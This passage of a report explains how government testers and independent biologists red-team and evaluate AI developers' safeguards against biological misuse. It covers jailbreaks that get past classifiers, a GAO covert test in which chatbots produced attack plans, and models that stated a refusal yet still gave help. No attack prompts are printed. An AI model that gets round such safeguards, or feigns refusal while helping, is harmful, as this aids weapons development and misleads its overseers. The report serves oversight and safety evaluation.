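# How governments and outside experts help enforce AI developers' safeguards against biological misuse

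## What are biosecurity safeguards, and what does it mean to enforce them?

Biosecurity safeguards are measures an AI developer takes to stop its systems from helping someone make or use a biological weapon. They matter mainly for large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. These models learn biology as part of their general training on text and, unlike a textbook, can answer follow-up questions. By July 2025, every leading developer's safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for and how it responds, mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Anthropic gave two reasons for the attention to biology. A virus can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it, and cheap DNA synthesis and standard laboratory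 kits have lowered the material barriers that once made such an attack very hard.

Developers design and run these safeguards. Governments and outside experts test them, receive some reports of misuse and, in a few places, can punish a company that neglects them. Enforcement against users means acting against a person who breaks the rules, for example by blocking a request, banning an account or informing the authorities. Companies do most of this themselves. Enforcement against developers means making a company keep adequate safeguards, for example through an order, a fine or a restriction on a model, and it has to come from outside the company.

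### From a request to a ban

Suppose someone with an ordinary subscription asks a chatbot how to make a dangerous virus. The first obstacle is the model itself, which developers train to decline most such requests. They show it examples of requests to decline and reward the answers that human or automated raters prefer. According to a brief on biological safeguards from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, this training changes how the model responds without removing what it has learned. A cleverly worded prompt, or "jailbreak", may still get the model to answer.

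Developers add classifiers, separate automated filters that read the request and the answer and block either one if it looks dangerous. Anthropic first put such filters on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The company released another model, Fable 5.2, in the autumn of 2026. When a classifier blocks a biology request to Fable 5.2, a different model, Opus 5, answers it instead, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explained.

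A patient user can get around a filter by breaking a project into harmless-looking questions or spreading them over several accounts. To catch this, developers monitor accounts. Software looks for patterns over time, such as repeated probing of the same sensitive subject, and people review what it flags. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, Google DeepMind has a team that reviews and investigates suspicious activity across its models. Staff can close the account and, in a serious case, tell the authorities. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic has blocked scientists whose work with Claude might have supported weapons development. The difficulty is telling a weapons project from a research project without prying into everyone's work.

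Even a good filter works only on the exchanges it screens. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that it had left its bioweapon classifiers off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result.

### Dual-use research and trusted access

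Much biological research is dual-use, meaning that its results could serve medicine or public health but could also be used to cause deliberate harm. Knowing how a virus enters a cell is useful to both a vaccine designer and an attacker, and a filter that checks only the question has little information to tell them apart.

Strict filters therefore block a lot of ordinary science. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports how several models responded to a question about saponin, a soap-like compound that laboratories use to break open human cells in clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Opus 5 answered, as did four models from other developers, two of which scored higher than Opus 5 when run in their strongest setting. The test covered only one question, and one of the two researchers marked the answers, but it shows how a false alarm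 can deny a legitimate user an answer.

Anthropic has been loosening its filters in response. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Blocks fell by about another 40% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. The company maintains that the newer safeguards are as robust as the old ones, a claim that an outside tester might want to check.

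Trusted access is another way to ease the conflict. The developer vets certain users, such as biodefence researchers, and gives them access to capabilities that it blocks for everyone else. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 to the public and as Mythos 5.2, with looser safeguards, to organisations that pass its checks. Biologists apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own schemes. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, draws a similar distinction in its BioTIER benchmark, which sorts prompts by whether everyone, only verified researchers or nobody should get an answer (*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, 2026).

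Vetting also has weaknesses. An applicant can use stolen credentials, and an honest researcher without a well-known institution may fail the check. Insiders are even harder to screen out, because someone who really works at a legitimate laboratory passes every identity check.

### Why published weights change the picture

The safeguards described so far depend on the developer keeping control of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. Protecting the weights from theft is therefore also a biosecurity safeguard, although computer security staff do the work. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to strengthen that protection, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was a precaution and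 that no security incident had prompted it.

Some developers choose to publish their models' weights, and these "open-weight" models are popular with researchers and businesses. However, publishing the weights severely weakens biosecurity safeguards. When someone runs a downloaded model on a private machine, no requests reach the developer, so it can't screen them with classifiers or ban the user's account. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but a user can undo this by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on chosen examples. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can add its own filters, but users can switch to another host or run the model themselves. The developer cannot recall the published copies.

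One safeguard that might in principle still work after a model is published is to leave dangerous material out of its training data, so that the model never learns it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a test of this idea on Evo 2, an open model that works on DNA sequences rather than ordinary language. Its developers had excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans. Other researchers later fine-tuned it on data from 110 such viruses, which gave it a modest ability to identify variants of the Covid-19 virus that escape immunity. The filtering may have reduced the performance an attacker could get and added to the effort required, but it did not prevent the model from gaining the ability.

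Developers of specialised biological tools also often publish them. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading tools, in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Once such a tool is public, the remaining defences lie outside AI, mainly with the companies that make DNA to order and can screen customers' orders.

### Capability thresholds and who declares them

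Developers tie their strongest safeguards to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company's own policy requires more protection, rather than putting them on every model. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making existing weapons, and CB-2 help with making new ones.

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training create a known biological threat. This level is close to CB-1. OpenAI first applied the rating to ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all raised their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background.

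The company that built the model writes the thresholds, decides whether the model has reached them, and can change them. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated definition for novel biological and chemical weapons among its policy changes.

Anthropic judges that its newest models fall between its two levels. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the report published with the model, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities because its weaknesses limit how far it can substitute for scarce human expertise. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5.2 lacks CB-2 abilities, after scientists used it on difficult research problems, one of them involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility,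 and the model repeatedly overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that verdict but objected to how Anthropic had reached it, because the company had not said what score would have triggered the threshold. This is a strong objection, because without that score outsiders can check the measurements but not the decision.

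### How much do the models help?

The right place for the thresholds depends on uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI system beyond what other resources, such as the internet, provide. Scientists disagree about how large uplift is. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, told the Financial Times there was not yet a consensus on the level of risk.

The most worrying evidence comes from written and computer-based tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting lab work, leading experts averaged about 22% on the portions they took, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. Anthropic gave volunteers up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and those with Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards did much better than those with only the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a similar result from *LLM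 Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based tasks than novices without them.

Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the feel for a procedure that people acquire by doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with such work. The trial assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 used the internet alone, and the other 77 used the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without classifiers, so the trial measured how much the models could help, not how well the classifiers worked.

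For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They had safety training and a short course in using LLMs, but nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to pick. Together, their tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy in place of a dangerous one. The main outcome was whether they completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

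Four of the 77 people with AI managed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This result provides no evidence that AI helped, and only weak evidence that it didn't. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large hindrance and a large benefit from AI.

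The more detailed measures suggest that AI may have helped somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

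*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and the think-tank RAND, suggests that poor laboratory technique explains fewer of the AI group's failures on the DNA task than the original count implied. In that count, 56 people appeared to have requested the right materials and only 12 of them (21%) completed the task. The volunteers' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks show that many of the 56 had requested several DNA fragments, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Of the 60 people who requested any materials, 33 used the correct fragments in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a workable method. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about double the original rate.

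Much of the failure therefore came earlier, at a step that needs no manual skill and where the models often gave bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. They acknowledge that their figure of 41% is an upper estimate, because the people who chose the wrong fragments might have failed at the bench anyway. The 29 may also simply have been the more careful workers.

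The trial remains the best evidence on what novices could do with the models of mid-2025, but it is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against reading it as an estimate of the worst case. It also left out obstacles that a real attacker would face, including obtaining the materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate steps into one project. Better advice from a newer model would not remove those obstacles. Only a new trial could show how much difference the advice makes, and even then, as Steph Guerra of RAND told the Financial Times, nobody can test someone actually building a bioweapon.

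### What an outside body needs

This uncertainty leaves developers with wide discretion. They judge how dangerous a model is, choose its safeguards and report how well those safeguards work. Whether an outside body can correct a bad judgement depends on what information it can get, what it can order developers to do and whom it answers to.

A tester with an ordinary account can check whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, but could not have discovered that Anthropic's filters were off for its contractors, because that takes access to internal records. An expert group may report a flaw in a classifier and the company may release the model anyway, whereas a regulator with legal powers may be able to demand a repair or impose a fine. Outside bodies also differ in whom they answer to. An evaluator that depends on a developer for money or access risks losing it by being blunt, and a government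 agency takes direction from politicians whose priorities change.

Three public bodies come up most often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the US Department of Commerce, tests AI models for national security risks and works with developers such as Anthropic on a voluntary basis. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, examined the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

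## What do government testers do with a developer's biological safeguards?

CAISI and UK AISI test AI models by agreement with the companies that build them. They run capability evaluations, which measure how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They also red-team the safeguards, which means that experts try to get past the refusals, classifiers and account monitoring so that the company can repair weak points before an attacker finds them.

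A red-teaming exercise usually starts with an agreement between the developer and the government body. The developer supplies versions of its model, some with safeguards reduced or removed. The testers look for ways around the safeguards and privately report what they find to the developer. The developer changes the safeguards, and the testers try again. Most of the public detail about this work comes from posts that OpenAI and Anthropic each published on 12 September 2025.

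### The agreement

The first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST, the Commerce Department standards agency that houses the institute, announced that the institute planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. UK AISI's work with the two companies is also voluntary, according to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

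These agreements set up a continuing relationship rather than a single test. Anthropic explained in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that its contact with both bodies began as consultations and grew into regular access to its systems at several stages of development. OpenAI likewise chose not to tie UK AISI's biological testing to any one product launch, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

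### What the testers receive

Government testers see much of the system that produces an answer or a refusal, while ordinary customers see only the result. OpenAI and Anthropic listed the following types of access, which OpenAI gave to UK AISI and Anthropic gave to both bodies.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased safeguards | Prototypes | Several early versions of its classifiers, then newer ones |
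| Models with less protection | "Helpful-only" versions with certain guardrails removed | A range from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded |
| Internal documents | Guidance on what counts as biological misuse | Safeguard designs, known weaknesses, safeguards reports and detailed content rules |
| View inside the filters | The written reasoning of its monitoring models | The classifiers' scores |
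| Account bans | Switched off during testing | Not mentioned |

A helpful-only model tries to answer every request because the developer has left out or removed the training that makes models refuse. Seeing how the filters judge each exchange mainly saves testers time. A classifier typically gives each exchange a score and blocks those above a set level. A tester who sees the score can tell whether one attempt came closer than the last, whereas an attacker learns only whether an exchange got through. A monitoring model's written reasoning can similarly show a tester why the model judged an exchange harmless.

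UK AISI looked for biological misuse as OpenAI's own policies define it. The test could show that the safeguards had let through a forbidden answer, but it did not assess whether OpenAI forbids the right things. The work with Anthropic seems to have been slightly broader. The company credits both bodies with testing its assumptions about monitoring and rapid response, and with identifying where its threat models, which describe how an attack might unfold, needed more evidence.

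### What an unprotected model reveals

When a public chatbot refuses a question about a dangerous virus, an outsider can't tell whether the model could have given a good answer without its safeguards. Testers can find out by putting the same question to a version without safeguards, which will answer as well as it can.

Testing a model without its safeguards shows how much harm could follow if they fail. A broken filter does little harm if the underlying model lacks dangerous biological knowledge, but if the model has expert-level knowledge, preventing misuse depends on the filter. The unprotected version also approximates what a thief would have after stealing the weights and removing the refusal training.

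Unprotected versions also help testers judge their own attacks. A jailbreak may produce an answer that looks alarming but is vague or wrong. Testers can compare it with the unprotected model's answer to the same question to see how much of the dangerous content the jailbreak obtained. Anthropic noted that helpful-only versions made it possible to score harmful answers more precisely.

Testing models with some safeguards removed also helps to locate weaknesses. Anthropic's testers could develop an attack on a model without safeguards, then try it against versions with progressively more protection. If the attack stops working once a particular filter is on, that filter is probably blocking it. OpenAI let UK AISI switch off selected protections to examine the remaining parts separately.

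However, these conditions favour the tester. Real attackers don't have the design documents, and they risk losing their accounts. Flaws that experts find this way are real, but finding them shows little about how likely an amateur would be to do the same. OpenAI fairly made this point about UK AISI's results, although a well-resourced attacker or a former employee might know more than an amateur.

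### UK AISI's tests of OpenAI

UK AISI began red-teaming OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025. The work covered GPT-5, the main model OpenAI released that summer, and ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer and was the first product OpenAI rated "High" in biology.

A team with expertise in both biosecurity and attacks on AI systems looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across many harmful requests. A universal jailbreak is more worrying than a trick that extracts one answer, because anyone planning a biological attack would need help with a long series of problems and would otherwise have to find a new trick for each.

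The testers examined everything from single answers to the complete product as a customer would use it. They probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they probed it again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations to follow up on particular results. The work continued through the release of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how it applied its enforcement policies, or trained its classifiers further. It also used the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found as a standing test to measure whether its monitoring system was improving.

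Testing the complete product was particularly useful. UK AISI found faults in how OpenAI had configured it that let harmful material through without triggering moderation. Testing the model alone would probably have missed these faults, because they lay in how the parts fitted together. OpenAI made several improvements in response, but did not publish how serious each report was or whether it had fully resolved all of them.

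According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak that evaded the full system, and they set off many moderation flags in the process. UK AISI inferred that monitoring would probably catch someone developing such an attack and that OpenAI would eventually ban them.

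This is encouraging, but universal jailbreaks still existed, even though they had become harder to find. OpenAI had also switched off account bans for the testers, so the exercise didn't measure how quickly it would have banned an attacker or whether the attacker could have continued from another account. The flags show that the system detected something, but not whether OpenAI would have acted in time.

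In its own post on the same day, UK AISI confirmed that it had received in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but referred readers to the companies' accounts for the results. It did not give its own count of problems there or judge how well OpenAI had fixed them.

CAISI had evaluated OpenAI's models for chemical and biological capabilities for more than a year, but the red-teaming that OpenAI described from July 2025 concerned computer security. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent and used them to build an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The months of repeated work on biology suggest that a classifier is harder to repair than a conventional software bug, because the company has to change what it recognises without blocking much more legitimate science.

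### The work on Anthropic's classifiers

CAISI and UK AISI tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters the company uses to detect and block jailbreaks. They examined several versions, including those on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 before release, and continued testing after the models were released.

The testers found a range of weaknesses. Anthropic patched some directly and improved its detection in response to others. It concluded that one universal jailbreak pointed to a whole class of vulnerabilities, so it restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. The testers also built automated tools for improving their attacks. These tools had recently produced another effective jailbreak, which Anthropic was still using to strengthen the safeguards when it published its account.

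The redesign shows why retesting matters. A patch may stop the exact attack in the report but not close variants of it, and a new design may introduce faults that the old one didn't have. In either case, someone needs to check the developer's claim that it has fixed the problem, preferably the people who found it.

Anthropic did not say how many problems the testers found or which body found each one, so its results can't be compared with the dozen or more reports at OpenAI. Even with a total, the comparison would mean little, because a long list can result from weak safeguards or from unusually thorough testing.

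Both companies argued that ongoing work with testers is more useful than a single evaluation before release. Anthropic communicated with the testers daily at critical moments and found that they uncovered more complex flaws as they came to know the system. It also runs public bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws. These bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle problems. Both companies have an interest in making the partnerships look good, but the specific changes they describe make their claim believable.

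Even testing this deep examines a filter only where the company has turned it on, so it would not have exposed the gap in Anthropic's screening of contractors.

### CAISI's programme since May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, including those with OpenAI and Anthropic, to reflect directions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover evaluations before release, assessment afterwards and other research.

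CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations concerned biology, or how many tested safeguards rather than capabilities, so the total does not show how often the government has red-teamed a company's biological safeguards.

CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from across the government. Evaluators from other agencies may take part in CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. This helps with biology because a specialist in attacking chatbots may not know whether an answer about a virus would work in a laboratory, or whether it supplies a step that a weapons programme would find difficult.

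The agreements also support testing in classified settings. There, a government can judge a model's answers using secret knowledge of how a weapon could work, or of what hostile groups are trying to do, without sharing that knowledge with the company. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a parallel project, in which the company worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier for nuclear misuse and then deployed it on conversations with Claude. Outsiders may never learn the results of a classified test.

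By October 2026, CAISI had been renamed CAISSI. NIST's description of it, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists biosecurity, along with cybersecurity and chemical weapons, as a focus of the centre's unclassified evaluations. It also tasks the centre with representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

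The centre receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The planned transfer of three senior officials to the White House, reported in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, has also raised doubts about the centre's independence.

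The Associated Press's report that the centre had stopped publishing its research is too strong, because since the summer NIST has listed new guidance on handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. But in August, members of Congress began asking why the centre's reports on the safety of certain systems had stopped appearing.

CAISI can also test open-weight models without an agreement with the developer, as shown by its published assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. However, its findings can do little to make copies already in circulation safer.

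In August 2026, two months after an executive order on AI, the White House finalised its own voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. The framework concerns hacking, not biology, as the title of Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) indicates. The administration had still not released the text a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

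### Testing by consent

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can require a company to hand over a model, order it to repair a safeguard or block a release. CAISI's mandate is to reach voluntary agreements and help industry write voluntary standards. If a developer rejects a finding, the testers can argue their case to the developer and inform their own governments. Other parts of a government may have stronger powers. In June 2026, for instance, the US temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, which CAISI has no power to do.

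In the OpenAI exercise, for example, the company itself decided to release ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 while the testing was still going on. It may have had good reasons, and it was fixing faults throughout, but its account describes no standard that UK AISI had to agree the products had met.

Because testing depends on a developer's consent, the developer can also end access. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving UK AISI the model to test. It was the first time the company had excluded the institute from its pre-release evaluations, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier, so not every American developer had stopped providing access.

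Mythos 5.1 was relevant to biology because, like the later Mythos 5.2, it had looser safeguards than Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model. UK AISI could have examined Fable 5.1 after its release, as any customer could, but that would not have shown what the model could do without the public version's safeguards.

Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, pointed out that a later review can still uncover problems, but the institute misses the period when a company can change its safeguards before launch. The loss is only partial for a model that stays on the company's own servers, because Anthropic can update a classifier at any time, though attackers could use the flaw until it does. Missing that period would be far more serious for an open-weight model.

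UK AISI later said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. Politico then reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this would be the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

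The British government negotiated with Washington and the companies to keep its access. On 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome." UK AISI later examined the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, so its cooperation with Anthropic resumed. Still, the episode showed that a company, or possibly a foreign government, can interrupt British testing without breaking any British law.

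Parliament could change this by giving UK AISI legal powers, but as of early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to regulate the most capable AI models. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or ministers were considering statutory requirements. In a letter to another committee later that month, Narayan (2026) answered similar questions by saying only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration."

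In his October speech, the UK's AI minister promised to legislate "wherever necessary". IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported both the promise and criticism from Nuala Polo, UK public policy lead at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. She pointed out that the plans included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Even a duty to report serious AI incidents was still under consideration, and it might apply only to operators of essential services, not to AI companies.

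The political mood has shifted since then. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI could cause significant harm without new guardrails and announced a Cabinet committee to oversee the government's work on AI. He quoted a letter in which UK AISI warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He also wants an international agreement under which independent experts can check how developers manage risks, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. None of this yet gives UK AISI a legal right to see a model.

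### A covert test of four public chatbots

In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. They used the publicly available products, so they needed no agreement, special access or legal power over the developers. The GAO released its report on 18 November.

The investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario involving an explosive device and the other two to an attack on the electricity grid. They did not test biology. Some kind of safeguard activated in all four chatbots, such as a refusal, the removal of information or a suspended account. The investigators got past these safeguards using common techniques, and the GAO reported that each chatbot produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. The GAO withheld the prompts and did not say which chatbot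 produced which plan.

The investigators checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the plans largely viable. For safety reasons, they did not test every instruction. But one plan proposed a date that matched no scheduled event, and others relied on inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*.

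The exercise was too small to rank the companies. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reported only four tests, one for each chatbot, and the chatbots did not all face the same scenario. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that the GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance.

Anthropic also questioned whether the chatbots were any better than ordinary internet searches. The GAO acknowledged that the information was not new but argued that the chatbots had assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. It had no comparison group working without AI, so it did not measure uplift. OpenAI objected that the report did not always separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what the investigators had added from their own experience and outside sources, which also makes it hard to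 tell how much the chatbots contributed.

The findings are even less informative about biological safeguards, because companies have built dedicated filters for biology. A failure to stop a question about explosives does not mean that those filters would have failed. The test does show that determined users could get around some safeguards on widely used products without inside knowledge. UK AISI's work at OpenAI could not show this directly, because its testers had so much help.

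Unlike an agreed test with account bans switched off, a covert test can also show how a company responds to someone it believes is an ordinary customer. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

Covert testing is less useful for repairing safeguards. The GAO's findings became public months after the tests, when companies had already replaced some of the models. Google said the tests involved earlier versions, while Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which now runs Grok, described stronger protections they had since introduced. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on GPT-6 Astra and said the newer model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. The GAO did not independently verify that result.

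## What do independent biology experts test, and what can their results show?

Developers also get help from biologists who work for neither the company nor a government. Some work for non-profits such as SecureBio, and others are contractors a company recruits for a single study. They write test questions, run uplift studies, try to break safeguards, and advise on which abilities and topics are dangerous enough to restrict.

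Exam questions test what a model knows, while an uplift study comes closer to measuring how much the model would help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum emphasises that red-teaming differs from both because it involves an opponent who adjusts to the model's replies.

Some red-teamers work under contract, while others take part in bug bounties, where the company may set a target such as finding a universal jailbreak. If nobody succeeds, the safeguard may be strong, or few skilled people may have tried.

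Advice on thresholds is harder to trace because the company makes the final decision. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has launched an international working group on biological evaluations with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. According to NTI, developers use findings from such evaluations when deciding whether to strengthen safeguards, restrict access, increase monitoring or change their release plans.

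### Who does the testing, and who publishes the results

For its 2025 study of bioweapon planning, Anthropic found participants through two contracting firms, SepalAI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the participants' plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Each group had only 8 to 10 people, so one unusually able participant could have shifted the result. Still, Anthropic was the only one of the seven developers in the institute's comparison that had run a human uplift trial.

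Anthropic has since run trials in virology. *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, reports the results of one. The newer model clearly helped, but participants who used it still averaged 4.3 critical failures, or serious errors, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Opus 4.6. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for people using Mythos Preview as an agent, which can carry out a series of steps by itself.

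A February 2026 system card from Anthropic lists two biology uplift trials, red-teaming by experts, and separate red-teaming with CAISI. Such a card is the company's own account of the work, and the company also decides what to conclude from the work and how to act on it. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was no riskier in chemistry and biology than Mythos 5, and gave Opus 5 the same protections as Opus 4.8. Anthropic also made the later judgment on Opus 5.5 itself.

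SecureBio has published its own findings on OpenAI's models. It had access to two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological filters switched off. SecureBio ran its benchmarks on the models, and three biologists with doctorates and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning them.

They found that GPT-5.5 usually recognised high-risk prompts and offered only general guidance, but it sometimes said it would refuse and then helped anyway. In one protein-design task, the model declined to recommend a tool for a dual-use purpose, then named several suitable tools. In another, it stated a refusal in every run, but its answers still earned some marks. An evaluator who counted only refusal statements would have recorded these responses as successes for the safeguards.

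Harmless-sounding explanations also weakened some refusals. SecureBio did not test jailbreaks systematically and was uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get around the safeguards. Its report is therefore good evidence of how GPT-5.5 handled experts' questions, but weak evidence of how the model would withstand a sustained attack.

For the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers also received a version without learned refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* explains that OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full abilities, while SecureBio kept control of its methods. The version without refusals reliably found a known way past a commercial program that screens DNA orders, although a real attacker would find the method inconvenient. The version OpenAI intended to launch refused the task. Comparing the two showed that refusal training, rather than a lack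 of knowledge, kept the launch version from answering.

Much of the published evidence on jailbreaks of GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, comes from automated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests with adversarial prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity, many written by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI uses for red-teaming. OpenAI also worked with an outside company, Gray Swan, but the card's Gray Swan benchmark covers a different problem, the hijacking of AI agents by instructions hidden in files or web pages.

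### How BioTIER scores a model

SecureBio designed BioTIER to test whether AI models answer dangerous questions and whether they refuse harmless ones. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, *BioTIER*, 2026). Experts reviewed each prompt in three rounds, kept only those they agreed on, and sorted them into three tiers.

| Tier | Prompts | Typical subjects | Who should get an answer |
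|---|---|---|---|
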